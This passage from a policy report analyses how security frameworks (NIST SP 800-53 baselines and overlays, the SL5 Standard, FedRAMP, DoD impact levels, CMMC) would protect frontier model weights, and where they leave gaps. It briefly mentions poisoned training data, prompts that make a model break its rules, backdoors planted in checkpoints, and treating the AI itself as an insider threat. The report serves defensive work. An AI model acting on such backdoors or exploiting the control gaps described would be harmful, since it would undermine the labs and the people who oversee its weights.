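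| Access control | AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people would have to approve the export of a checkpoint | **No** |
| Audit | AU-10, non-repudiation | Records would tie each export of a checkpoint to a particular person or program | Yes |
| Audit | AU-9(5), dual authorization | No administrator could delete the access logs alone | **No** |
| Configuration | CM-7(5), allow-by-exception | An inference server could run only the programs on an approved list | Yes |
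| Configuration | CM-5(4), dual authorization | Two people would have to approve a change to the inference server's software | **No** |
| Media | MP-6(1), tracking and verification | Staff would track each drive that had held weights and verify that someone had wiped or destroyed it | Yes |
| Media | MP-6(7), dual authorization | Two people would have to approve the wiping of such a drive | **No** |
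| Boundary protection | SC-7(5), deny by default | The network would block all traffic to and from the inference server except approved connections | Yes |
| Boundary protection | SC-7(21), isolation of components | The checkpoint store would sit on its own part of the network, away from email and office computers | Yes |
| Boundary protection | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The lab would have to stop weights from leaving, and test this regularly by trying to get data out | **No** |
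| Cryptography | SC-28(1), protection at rest | The lab would encrypt checkpoints in storage | Yes |
| Cryptography | SC-28(3), cryptographic keys | The keys would stay in protected hardware, where an intruder on the server could not simply copy them | **No** |
| Supply chain | SR-10, inspection | Staff would inspect accelerators and servers for signs of tampering | Yes |
| Supply chain | SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | Engineers would test new accelerators before accepting delivery | **No** |

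The catalog has five dual authorization controls, four of which are in the table, but no baseline includes any of them. The high baseline requires a lab to separate duties and to give people no more access than their jobs need, but a trusted administrator whose job includes moving checkpoints could still copy one without a second person's approval.

The omission of SC-7(10) is more surprising, because the purpose of protecting weights is to prevent exfiltration. Omitting it makes more sense for ordinary office systems, where users send documents out all day and a theft is hard to tell from a normal email. A terabyte of weights is much easier to distinguish from normal traffic.

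The high baseline requires encryption for data in storage and in transit, but this encryption cannot protect weights while an accelerator is using them. SC-49, which uses hardware to separate one part of a system from another, could help, but it is also outside the baseline.

NIST explains such gaps by listing several conditions that its baselines do not address, including insider threats, classified information and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers who get into a network and stay there. An organization that faces any of these conditions probably needs more controls from the catalog. A frontier lab has to expect both insiders and persistent attackers, so by NIST's account the high baseline is only a starting point for protecting weights.

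### Overlays for supercomputers and AI

A lab could choose the extra controls itself, but an overlay saves the many organizations that run similar systems from repeating the same work. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that come from tailoring a baseline. One group tailors the baseline for a kind of system and publishes the result for others to use.

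AI training clusters closely resemble scientific supercomputers, for which NIST's High-Performance Computing Security Working Group released a final overlay, SP 800-234, in May 2026, a year after the first public draft. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who include staff from NASA and the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, started from the moderate baseline and adapted 60 controls. They wanted to protect these machines without slowing them much, which is difficult because thousands of processors may have to wait for the slowest one, so a security scan on a single machine can hold up the rest.

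The overlay is meant partly for AI. Guo and colleagues list AI training as one use of these computers and protecting the models as one reason to secure them. But the high baseline has 83 more controls than the moderate one (370 − 287), and several of them matter a great deal for protecting weights. These include penetration testing, isolation of sensitive components, protection against hardware tampering, and a check that software carries a valid digital signature. A lab could apply the overlay's advice on performance and add these controls itself. Guo and colleagues expect some users to customize the overlay further.

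NIST also has a project specifically for AI, which it called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026. It is now Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

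- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several AI agents together;
- developing AI systems.

The overlay for developers would be the most useful to a frontier lab, and NIST names model weights among the components the project should cover. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but a year later the newest document on the project's page was an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which includes programs that score loan applications.

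In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, and invites suggestions for alternatives. The moderate baseline is reasonable for a bank that runs a small fraud detection model, but it is too low for a frontier developer, whose weights would put the system in the high category under the government's rules. A developer overlay could still be valuable if it identified the right additional controls, because a lab could apply them on top of the high baseline. NIST intends all the overlays to be voluntary.

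### The SL5 Standard

The most ambitious overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), comes from outside the government. It sets out requirements for a lab that wants to withstand the most capable states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. The group's small core team works with about 100 technical participants from AI labs, government and data center companies. A separate group of senior security leaders gives advice.

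The draft came out of nine months of workshops and research by five working groups, which covered machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, among others. Being thanked does not imply endorsement, but few security standards for AI have had this much help from people who would have to implement them. The labs also have an interest in requirements they can afford, though meeting the draft's requirements does not look especially cheap.

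Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for building on SP 800-53. High-security organizations already use it and have tested it in practice. A company that has implemented its controls can add an overlay fairly easily. An overlay also lists only what is new, so readers do not have to search through hundreds of familiar requirements. The second reason is weaker for a young company that has never followed the catalog, because it would have to implement the underlying controls first.

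Each entry in the SL5 Standard reprints NIST's control, sets some of the values that NIST leaves to the organization, and adds guidance where needed. IA-3, for example, requires a system to identify certain devices before they connect, and lets the organization choose which ones. The SL5 Standard specifies the accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated zone for systems that can access the weights directly. These chips must prove their identity to each other cryptographically, without relying on the host computer, which an attacker might control.

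Other controls need more adaptation. NIST wrote SI-3 for viruses and other malicious code, and the SL5 Standard extends it to poisoned training data and to text that tricks a model into breaking its rules. The extension is reasonable, but antivirus software can often recognize a known virus, whereas nobody can yet reliably recognize poisoned data.

Version 0.1, published in March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. A comparison with NIST's baselines shows that 22 of the 43 lie outside the high baseline:

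| Family | Controls in the SL5 Standard | Outside NIST's high baseline | Examples from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | 3 | Dual authorization; human review of suspicious incoming data |
| Configuration management | 1 | 0 | |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | 0 | |
| Physical protection | 3 | 3 | Double-door entrances; limits on electronic emissions |
| Program management | 1 | 1 | Insider threat program |
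| Personnel security | 3 | 0 | |
| Acquisition | 5 | 1 | Custom development of critical components |
| Supply chain | 9 | 4 | Several suppliers; tests before accepting hardware |
| Communications protection | 11 | 7 | Preventing exfiltration; protected key storage |
| System integrity | 5 | 3 | Checks on startup software |
| Total | 43 | 22 | |

The insider threat program is a program management control, a type that NIST treats as an organization-wide duty and assigns to no baseline. One supply chain control, an inventory of suppliers, comes from a separate NIST publication, SP 800-161. Ten of the 43 entries are mainly instructions for the lab to follow that publication, so the standard's advice on suppliers is less original than the number of controls suggests.

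The overlay format also has limits. The standard puts its construction rules in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent to them, and it relies on another document to define its five tiers of staff.

Thiergart and colleagues chose the 43 controls because they take a long time to put in place, and the list is not a complete security program. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. A company can change a password policy in a week, but it needs years to construct a shielded building or influence the design of a chip. Security features have to be in an accelerator's design before the manufacturer finalizes it, so a lab that waits until the chips are on sale can only choose among the features they already have.

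Most of the remaining controls will come from existing government baselines. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map the requirements of Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's grade for cloud services that hold Secret information, to those of SL5. IL6 incorporates the CNSS rules, which are stricter than NIST's in places. For instance, the CNSS rules require a check on startup software wherever the hardware supports it, while NIST's high baseline does not. The mapping should therefore fill some of the gaps with existing requirements.

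An unsigned prototype website, *SL5 Control Catalog*, shows how the finished overlay might work. It starts from IL6, changes some selections and adds new controls. Users can then add further sets of controls if they assume, for example, that the AI itself is an insider threat or that the construction firm is untrustworthy. Two of the four options are still placeholders.

### What a baseline cannot show

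A baseline's main weakness is that it shows which safeguards exist without showing which attackers they would stop. A lab could satisfy an assessor on all 370 high-baseline controls and still have its weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

Part of the problem is that FIPS 199 categorizes a system by the harm a failure would cause, regardless of who might attack it or how hard they would try. The top grade is "high", which both an agency's emergency dispatch system and a frontier model's weights could receive, although no state is likely to spend $1 billion attacking the dispatch system. RAND's security levels start from the attacker, which is probably their greatest advantage for protecting weights.

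The controls are deliberately general, and NIST acknowledges that they may not be detailed enough to implement. A lab with three approved connections and a lab with three thousand could both pass the control on blocking network traffic by default. SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests at a frequency that the organization chooses, so a lab could choose "every five years". An assessor might object, but the control sets no minimum frequency.

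Assessors have traditionally marked each control as satisfied or not. NIST points out that one failure may not matter much if other controls do the same job, and suggests also judging groups of controls by what they achieve together. For model weights, the opposite error is more dangerous: every control can pass on its own while an attacker still gets through gaps between them.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows that a safeguard can work as intended and still fail to stop an attack. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a network management program and used it to get into several US federal agencies. Federal policy required these agencies to apply NIST's controls. The update carried the software company's genuine digital signature, so a check for signed software would have accepted it.

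Better evidence comes from people who try to break in. The high baseline's requirement for penetration testing by an independent team is a strength, but the baseline does not require exercises that imitate a particular adversary (CA-8(2)), attempts to break into the building (CA-8(3)), or searches for intruders already in the network (RA-10). A lab could add these from the catalog. Even then, if ten testers failed to steal the weights in a month, that would be encouraging but fairly weak evidence that a thousand experts with several years would also fail.

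The SL5 Standard partly addresses this problem because its controls were chosen with a specific attacker in mind. The effect of some requirements can also be calculated directly. For example, if hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, anyone can work out how long a theft through that connection would take. Other requirements lack comparable evidence. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defenses against malicious data are not good enough for sophisticated attackers, and they tell labs to invest in research. Their definition of SL5 includes the word "plausibly", which is appropriate because nobody has yet built the design and attacked it.

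The high baseline is still worth implementing. Most of its controls address ordinary failings, such as forgotten accounts, missing logs and outdated software. Intelligence services exploit these too, since they have no reason to use a rare and expensive technique on a lab they can enter with a stolen password.

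## FedRAMP High and Defense Department cloud impact levels

A lab that applies the NIST catalog on its own also judges whether the result is good enough. Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, an independent assessor checks the controls, and a federal agency decides whether to trust the service with its data. The General Services Administration runs the program for commercial cloud services, which now include several AI products. The Defense Department has its own stricter impact levels, the highest of which covers Secret information.

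FedRAMP renamed much of its process in 2026. An "authorization" became a "certification", and the Low, Moderate and High levels became Classes B, C and D, with a new entry-level Class A below them. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that too many people wrongly took an authorization to mean that the whole government accepted the risk of using a service.

### From the boundary to monitoring

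Suppose a lab wants to sell a federal agency access to its model at the High level. Under the established process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog, the lab and the agency go through these steps:

1. Draw the boundary. The lab lists the servers, networks and outside services that are likely to handle the agency's data or affect its security. The assessment covers what is on the list.
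2. Write the security plan. The lab describes how it implements each control. Under the 2026 rules this becomes a "security decision record", because FedRAMP wants to know what a company has done, not what it plans to do.
3. Hire an assessor. The lab pays a firm that FedRAMP recognizes to examine the evidence and try to break in.
4. Get an agency's decision. An agency official reads the results, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and signs a letter to that effect. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision.
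5. Keep monitoring. The lab looks for new flaws, reports to its agency customers, and pays for a new assessment each year.

Under the current rules, which FedRAMP (2026) published in June, the independent assessment must be no more than three months old when the lab applies, and the lab must have checked its own package within the past week.

Monitoring used to consist largely of a monthly scan for known software flaws, which FedRAMP (2026) now calls insufficient. From December 7, 2026, companies must judge whether an attacker could reach each flaw from the internet and exploit it, and must assume that the attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the new rules after March 7, 2027.

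FedRAMP also tests whether companies read their email, because an emergency warning in 2025 failed to reach many of them. In July 2026, 652 services passed this test and 10 failed, even after several reminders and calls to their customers. FedRAMP named the 10 services and gave their providers two weeks to produce a plan or lose certification. The test is very basic, but unlike a voluntary standard, it is enforced by an outside official who can take away a certification the company wants to keep.

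### Controls, time and cost

FedRAMP's baselines are somewhat larger than NIST's. Schellman, an assessment firm, counts 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. Elevate's *FedRAMP Controls* gives the same figures for Classes B, C and D. The High baseline therefore has 40 more controls than NIST's:

410 − 370 = 40

Some of FedRAMP's additions to NIST's baselines would help protect weights. FedRAMP High requires exercises that imitate a real adversary (CA-8(2)), which NIST's high baseline leaves out. FedRAMP's list for Moderate also includes analyzing outgoing traffic for covert data theft (SI-4(18)). But the High list, like NIST's, does not require two people to approve sensitive commands, changes to the software, or the deletion of logs.

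Until 2026, FedRAMP also filled in most of the blanks that NIST leaves in its controls, but it has now removed nearly all of these values. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) argues that each minimum had become a maximum, since almost no company promised more than the stated value. If the rule required a task every 30 days, a company that did it daily would still promise only the 30-day interval. Companies now state what they actually do, and agencies judge whether it is enough.

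That may work for an agency's own data, because the agency has a reason to read the answers carefully. It works less well for model weights, because many of the people a theft could harm are not customers and will never see the package. A fixed minimum is more valuable to them.

The process has also been slow. In 2024, the White House budget office ordered FedRAMP to speed it up (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). FedRAMP (2025) expected a new route to solve most of the problems with Rev5 at the Low and Moderate levels. It planned to open that route by the end of March 2026, but the route opened in the summer.

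Costs are harder to establish. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, collected estimates from several cloud companies for a January 2024 report. The estimates ranged from about $300,000 to $3.7 million. FedRAMP (2026) considered making companies report what they pay for assessments, but dropped the idea in February. A frontier lab can easily afford a few million dollars, but the delay is a bigger problem because a model may be out of date before its paperwork is finished.

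### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP created a new process called 20x to address the delay, and it will replace Rev5. A company no longer needs an agency sponsor, and it demonstrates results, called Key Security Indicators, instead of describing each control at length. One indicator covers restricting network traffic, and another covers replacing passwords with safer ways to log in. A Class C service needs at least two automated checks for each indicator and six months of records. A Class D service needs four checks and 18 months of records, although a new service can start with a commitment to collect them.

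Automated checks suit AI companies, whose systems change too fast for an annual document to stay accurate. They can also show that a safeguard was working between assessor visits, but they measure only the indicators that someone chose.

AI companies are among the first users of 20x. According to Will, in early November 2026 the search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a full Class C certification. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot version of Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot version of Class B. An Anthropic product was among the nearly 100 that had started the process. No product had a 20x certification at Class D, the old High level.

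A lab that wants High must therefore still use Rev5, and FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* confirms that the lab needs an agency sponsor. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, though existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The 20x version of Class D is due in 2027, but Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) reports that FedRAMP has delayed the pilot to January and extended this phase to at least June. If the schedule slips again, Rev5 could close to new applicants before the 20x route to High opens.

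The new Class D may be worth waiting for. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 proposal, aims for more assurance than the old High level and adds indicators for foreign ownership and influence. FedRAMP expects few commercial services to invest in meeting Class D. The first three phases of 20x covered only services that run on someone else's certified cloud. FedRAMP plans to write rules in 2027 for companies that operate their own hardware, which would include any lab that serves its model from its own data center.

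### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level (IL), according to the most sensitive data they may hold. There are four: 2, 4, 5 and 6. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbors years ago and never renumbered the rest. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants a provisional authorization at one of these levels, and the military office that wants to use the service then makes its own decision. The agency's security requirements guide for cloud computing sets out the main differences:

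| Level | Data it may hold | Separation from other customers | Who may run it | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified information | Software separation; may share hardware with the public | Staff with basic background checks | Internet |
| IL4 | CUI | Stronger software separation | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | The military's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
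| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Hardware generally reserved for federal customers | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Same as IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate hardware in facilities cleared for classified work | US citizens with a Secret clearance | The military's Secret network, which is separate from the internet |

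Top Secret information needs a different approval under the intelligence agencies' rules.

IL6 is a stack of four sets of requirements. The *SL5 Control Catalog* lists them from the bottom up, and each one overrides those below it where they disagree:

1. FedRAMP High, the general baseline for cloud services.
2. CNSSI 1253, the rules for national security systems.
3. The Classified Information Overlay, which adapts those rules to systems that hold classified files.
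4. FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's own additions for cloud services.

Suppose FedRAMP High let a company choose how often to review its access logs, CNSSI 1253 required a monthly review, and the overlay required a weekly one. The company would have to review the logs weekly, unless FedRAMP+ set a different interval. Now that FedRAMP has removed most of its fixed values, the layers above it have to supply more of them.

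For protecting weights, the most useful changes between IL2 and IL6 are probably those in the table. An isolated network removes many of the routes by which a terabyte of weights could leave, and separate hardware keeps other customers' software off the same machines. A lab could adopt both measures without the government's permission, but it could not issue the clearances.

### Which copies the boundary covers

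Frontier models have been available at the upper levels since at least April 2025, when Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models, was authorized at IL6. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, an AI site for its staff, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model, and described the site's tools as certified for IL5. Gemini for Government also has the 20x pilot certification at Class B, roughly the old Low level. The grade applies to a particular installation and approval process, not to the model itself.

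An authorization is also meant to protect the government's data, not the vendor's property. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells companies to include everything "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The weights on the servers that answer an agency's questions are inside the boundary because the agency's data passes through them. Most other copies of the same file have nothing to do with that data:

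| Copy of the weights | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Servers that answer the agency's users | Yes |
| Systems that deliver new versions of the model to those servers | Probably, because altered weights could corrupt the agency's results |
| Servers that answer commercial customers | No, if they are separate |
| Checkpoints on the training cluster | Usually no |
| Researchers' machines | Usually no |

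If a lab has 100 full copies of a model and five of them serve the government, then a perfect government service still leaves:

100 − 5 = 95 copies outside the boundary

A thief needs only one of them and would presumably choose the least protected.

The boundary could reasonably be drawn wider to include the training cluster. If an intruder planted a hidden behavior in a checkpoint, the altered model might later give an agency false answers, so the cluster is arguably "likely to impact" the integrity of federal data. This reading would give the lab a reason to prevent tampering with checkpoints, but not to prevent copying, which does not harm the agency's data.

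The grade has the same problem, because an agency chooses the level of protection based on its own information and the harm that a service failure would cause. FedRAMP reserves Class D for services whose failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life, and warns that this class requires "an immense investment". The Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's Class C service. If such a department used a frontier model to summarize comments on farm policy, Class C might be appropriate for the comments, even if the model could also find serious flaws in other people's software.

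A High or IL6 authorization is good evidence about the security of one installation of a model, because an outside firm has tested that installation and a government official was satisfied. Some of the benefit may extend to the lab's other systems, since a lab often uses the same login system, staff training and hiring checks everywhere. But the authorization does not cover the lab as a whole. An authorization scheme for AI developers themselves, such as the one RAND has proposed, would have to draw its boundary around the weights and include every system that handles them.

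### Commercial AI in classified clouds

The boundary would also have to cover training if companies trained their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, describes plans for secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on such data. Commercial models were already using classified data to answer questions, for example to analyze targets in Iran, but they were not being trained on it.

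An accredited data center would combine a copy of the company's model with surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

A model can memorize parts of its training data, so anyone who stole a military version trained on classified data might be able to recover secrets from it. The government would therefore have a strong reason to classify those weights and, as with any model built for it, the legal power to do so. The rules for classified systems would then protect the weights, including the checkpoints, as classified information in their own right. The original commercial model would gain no protection from this. A thief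 who stole that version from the company's ordinary servers would not get the military secrets but would still get most of the model's general ability.

Classified training requires computing power cleared for classified work, which is scarce. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents accelerators to AI labs, and Leidos, a large defense contractor, announced a plan to provide it. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that CoreWeave would run its usual platform inside SCIFs, accredited rooms for handling the most tightly held intelligence. Customers could both train and use models there. Leidos would handle the parts that CoreWeave cannot, including accreditation and security operations.

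The division of work suggests that meeting the security requirements is harder than supplying computing capacity. CoreWeave already had more than a gigawatt of capacity running, but it lacked an approved building, cleared staff, and a version of its cloud that works without the public internet. The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny compared with that existing capacity, because few places can legally hold the equipment.

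If it is built, this cloud would be a useful precedent for protecting weights. Engineers would learn how much performance a large AI cluster loses when it meets these rules, and some of the same people run clusters for commercial labs, including Anthropic. But the companies had not signed definitive agreements at the time of the announcement, and the schedule depends on what Congress and the agencies will fund.

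### The export rule of January 2025

The US government once tried to apply standards like these directly to model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It placed export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In many foreign countries, companies could store these weights only under security conditions, which for approved data centers drew on FedRAMP High.

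The rule solved one problem with FedRAMP because it covered weights and hardware rather than an agency's data. Export law also applies to companies that sell nothing to the government. But the rule's conditions depended on location, so a lab that kept every copy of its weights in the United States would not have needed to meet them, even though a foreign intelligence service can break into a data center in Virginia as well as one in Malaysia.

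On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Officials promised a replacement and meanwhile negotiated conditions case by case. In November 2025, the department approved large chip sales to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Negotiated conditions can be stricter than a general rule, but outsiders usually cannot read them, and other companies cannot prepare for them.

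### The stolen signing key

Two failures at Microsoft give some idea of how well authorized clouds protect even the data they are supposed to protect.

In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that the company's systems used to certify that a user had logged in. The key let the hackers forge proof that they were someone else. They broke into an email service that had a FedRAMP authorization and read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

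In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage. A separate flaw let the key open business and government accounts too. When the board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

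The weakness was in a consumer system, but it gave access to government mailboxes. A lab could have a similar weakness if it used the same login system for its office staff and its weight storage. Even if every control on the storage servers passed its assessment, a forged login would still look like a researcher doing normal work.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department's security team had written its own alert for unusual access to mail, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive subscription. Microsoft later made more of these logs available at no extra charge. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and the company began a large program to improve its security. The board also recommended that FedRAMP periodically reexamine older authorizations and carry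 out special reviews after serious incidents. This was sensible advice, since an authorization provides little assurance if it is not reviewed after such a theft.

### The digital escorts

The second case involved the Defense Department's rules about who may work on its systems. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems, including ones at IL4 and IL5. The engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", cleared workers in the United States who entered the commands for them.

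This formally satisfied the requirement, because only an eligible American had direct access to the system. But many of the escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers they were supervising. One escort told ProPublica that they could not tell whether a command was malicious, so they had to trust the engineers.

Microsoft replied that its practices were consistent with government requirements, that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts during the authorization process. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department. The plan mentioned escorted access but omitted that some of the engineers were in China, so an official could have approved the arrangement without knowing this.

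Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. In August he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft and an outside audit of the program. In September the department changed its cloud rules to ban staff in China from this work. The new rules also require escorts to have relevant technical skills and companies to keep detailed records of what foreign staff do.

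Frontier labs employ people from many countries and buy support from suppliers with staff in many more, so they could easily end up with a similar arrangement. A lab might forbid outside engineers from accessing the servers that hold its weights, then have a junior employee paste in whatever commands a supplier sends during an outage. The employee would need to understand the commands and have the authority to refuse them while the service was down.

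## Controlled unclassified information and CMMC certification

Much of the Defense Department's sensitive information is held outside authorized clouds, on the computers of the companies that design and build military equipment. The department has estimated that there are 220,000 to 300,000 of these companies. The more sensitive part of the unclassified information they hold is called controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is how the department checks that they protect it. For an AI lab, CMMC could be a middle tier between assessing its own security and taking on the rules for classified contracts. In July 2026, however, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, which were the best reason to copy it.

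### When weights become CUI

CSIAC's *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* explains that CUI replaced older agency markings such as "for official use only". The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, quotes the federal definition, under which information is CUI only if the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses the information and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on handling it. An official's opinion that a file is sensitive is therefore not enough to make it CUI.

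A model built under a defense contract meets the first condition. It could meet the second as controlled technical information, a category that covers technical data and software with a military or space use. The category does not mention weights, but it would be odd to protect the program that runs a targeting model and not the model itself. Even outside that category, unpublished weights produced under the contract would normally be federal contract information (FCI), a broader and less sensitive class of material that companies generate for the government.

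Export-controlled weights are CUI only if they also meet the first condition, even though export control is one of the CUI categories. The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models, for example, did not turn the weights on the company's servers into CUI, because Anthropic had developed the models for its own business.

CUI and CMMC rules do not cover a purely commercial model, even if the lab sells the Defense Department access to it. CMMC also exempts contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. If the lab gives an agency a copy of the weights to test, the agency may have to protect that copy as CUI because it contains the lab's trade secrets. This does not make the lab's other copies CUI.

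Contractors often cannot tell what the government considers CUI. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that companies identified the department's inconsistent marking as a main difficulty. A lab building a military version of its model would want the contract to specify whether the weights, checkpoints and training data are CUI.

### SP 800-171 and SP 800-172

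Companies that hold CUI for the department must follow NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements in its second revision. NIST derived most of them from the moderate baseline of its larger catalog, leaving out controls that are the government's responsibility or have little to do with confidentiality. The resulting list is much shorter than the high baseline and does little to address an attacker who wants to alter a checkpoint without copying it. The second revision has no family of supply chain requirements. NIST added one in the third revision in 2024, but the department still uses the second.

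A companion document, SP 800-172, adds requirements for companies that face advanced persistent threats. Mondaq's *Finally the CMMC Final Rule* notes that CMMC's top level uses 24 of them. Several would be valuable to a lab, including a round-the-clock security operations center, penetration tests at least once a year, and searches for intruders already in the network.

The first requirement in SP 800-172 is dual authorization for critical operations, but CMMC does not require it. A lab could therefore reach CMMC's highest level even if one administrator could export a checkpoint alone.

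### Three levels and a suspended rollout

CMMC itself adds few safeguards. Its main purpose is to make companies demonstrate that they have implemented the ones their contracts already require. The levels work as follows:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who was meant to assess | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year | No change |
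| 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years | The company only |
| 3 | High-value CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department, every three years | Suspended |

A senior official of the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments routine for Level 2 from November 10, 2026. Phase 3, a year later, would have added government assessments for Level 3, and Phase 4 would have extended CMMC to all applicable contracts in November 2028.

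On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. Officials may no longer require outside or government certification in new contracts and must remove the requirement from existing ones, according to Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors must still follow SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents within the 72 hours allowed by the contract clause. The department can still carry out selected assessments itself.

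A task force then had 60 days to review the program. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses and that in late October it outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The suspension runs until further notice, so CMMC is still in Phase 1 as of December 2026.

### Scoring a weight store

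At Level 2, the assessor starts with 110 points and deducts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The deductions can total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Suppose a lab builds a model under a defense contract, the weights are CUI, and the lab assesses the system that stores the checkpoints. It meets all but six requirements:

| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
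|---|---|
| Control where CUI may flow | 1 |
| Separate duties, so that no one person controls a sensitive process | 1 |
| Train staff to recognize insider threats | 1 |
| Protect stored CUI | 1 |
| Give people no more access than their jobs need | 3 |
| Block network traffic by default | 5 |

Score: 110 − (4 × 1) − 3 − 5 = 98  
Threshold for conditional status: 80% of 110 = 88

The score is well above the threshold, but the lab does not yet qualify. A company with conditional status can win a contract while it fixes its remaining gaps, but with a narrow exception for encryption, those gaps must each be worth only one point. A few one-point requirements can't wait either, though none of the four above is among them. The lab has to fix the last two gaps first:

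98 + 3 + 5 = 106

The lab now has conditional status and 180 days to meet the other four requirements. During that time, it could have a score of 106 out of 110 while its checkpoint store has unprotected files, no limits on where they go, and an administrator who can copy them without anyone else's involvement.

The point values make more sense for the companies CMMC was designed for. A parts manufacturer routinely sends drawings to customers and suppliers, so weak passwords and unpatched computers probably endanger it more than poor control over the flow of files. For a weight store, poor control over that flow is probably the greater danger, because almost nothing should leave the store and the people who run it are among the most likely thieves.

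A perfect score of 110 would still leave much of a weight store's security unmeasured. No requirement limits how many gigabytes can leave in a day, protects weights while an accelerator is computing on them, or covers tampering with the accelerators before delivery. As with a cloud authorization, the assessment covers only the systems that handle the government's information and those that protect them, so poor security around the commercial model from which the military version was made would not lower the lab's score.

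### Compliance and cost

Self-assessment has a poor record. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

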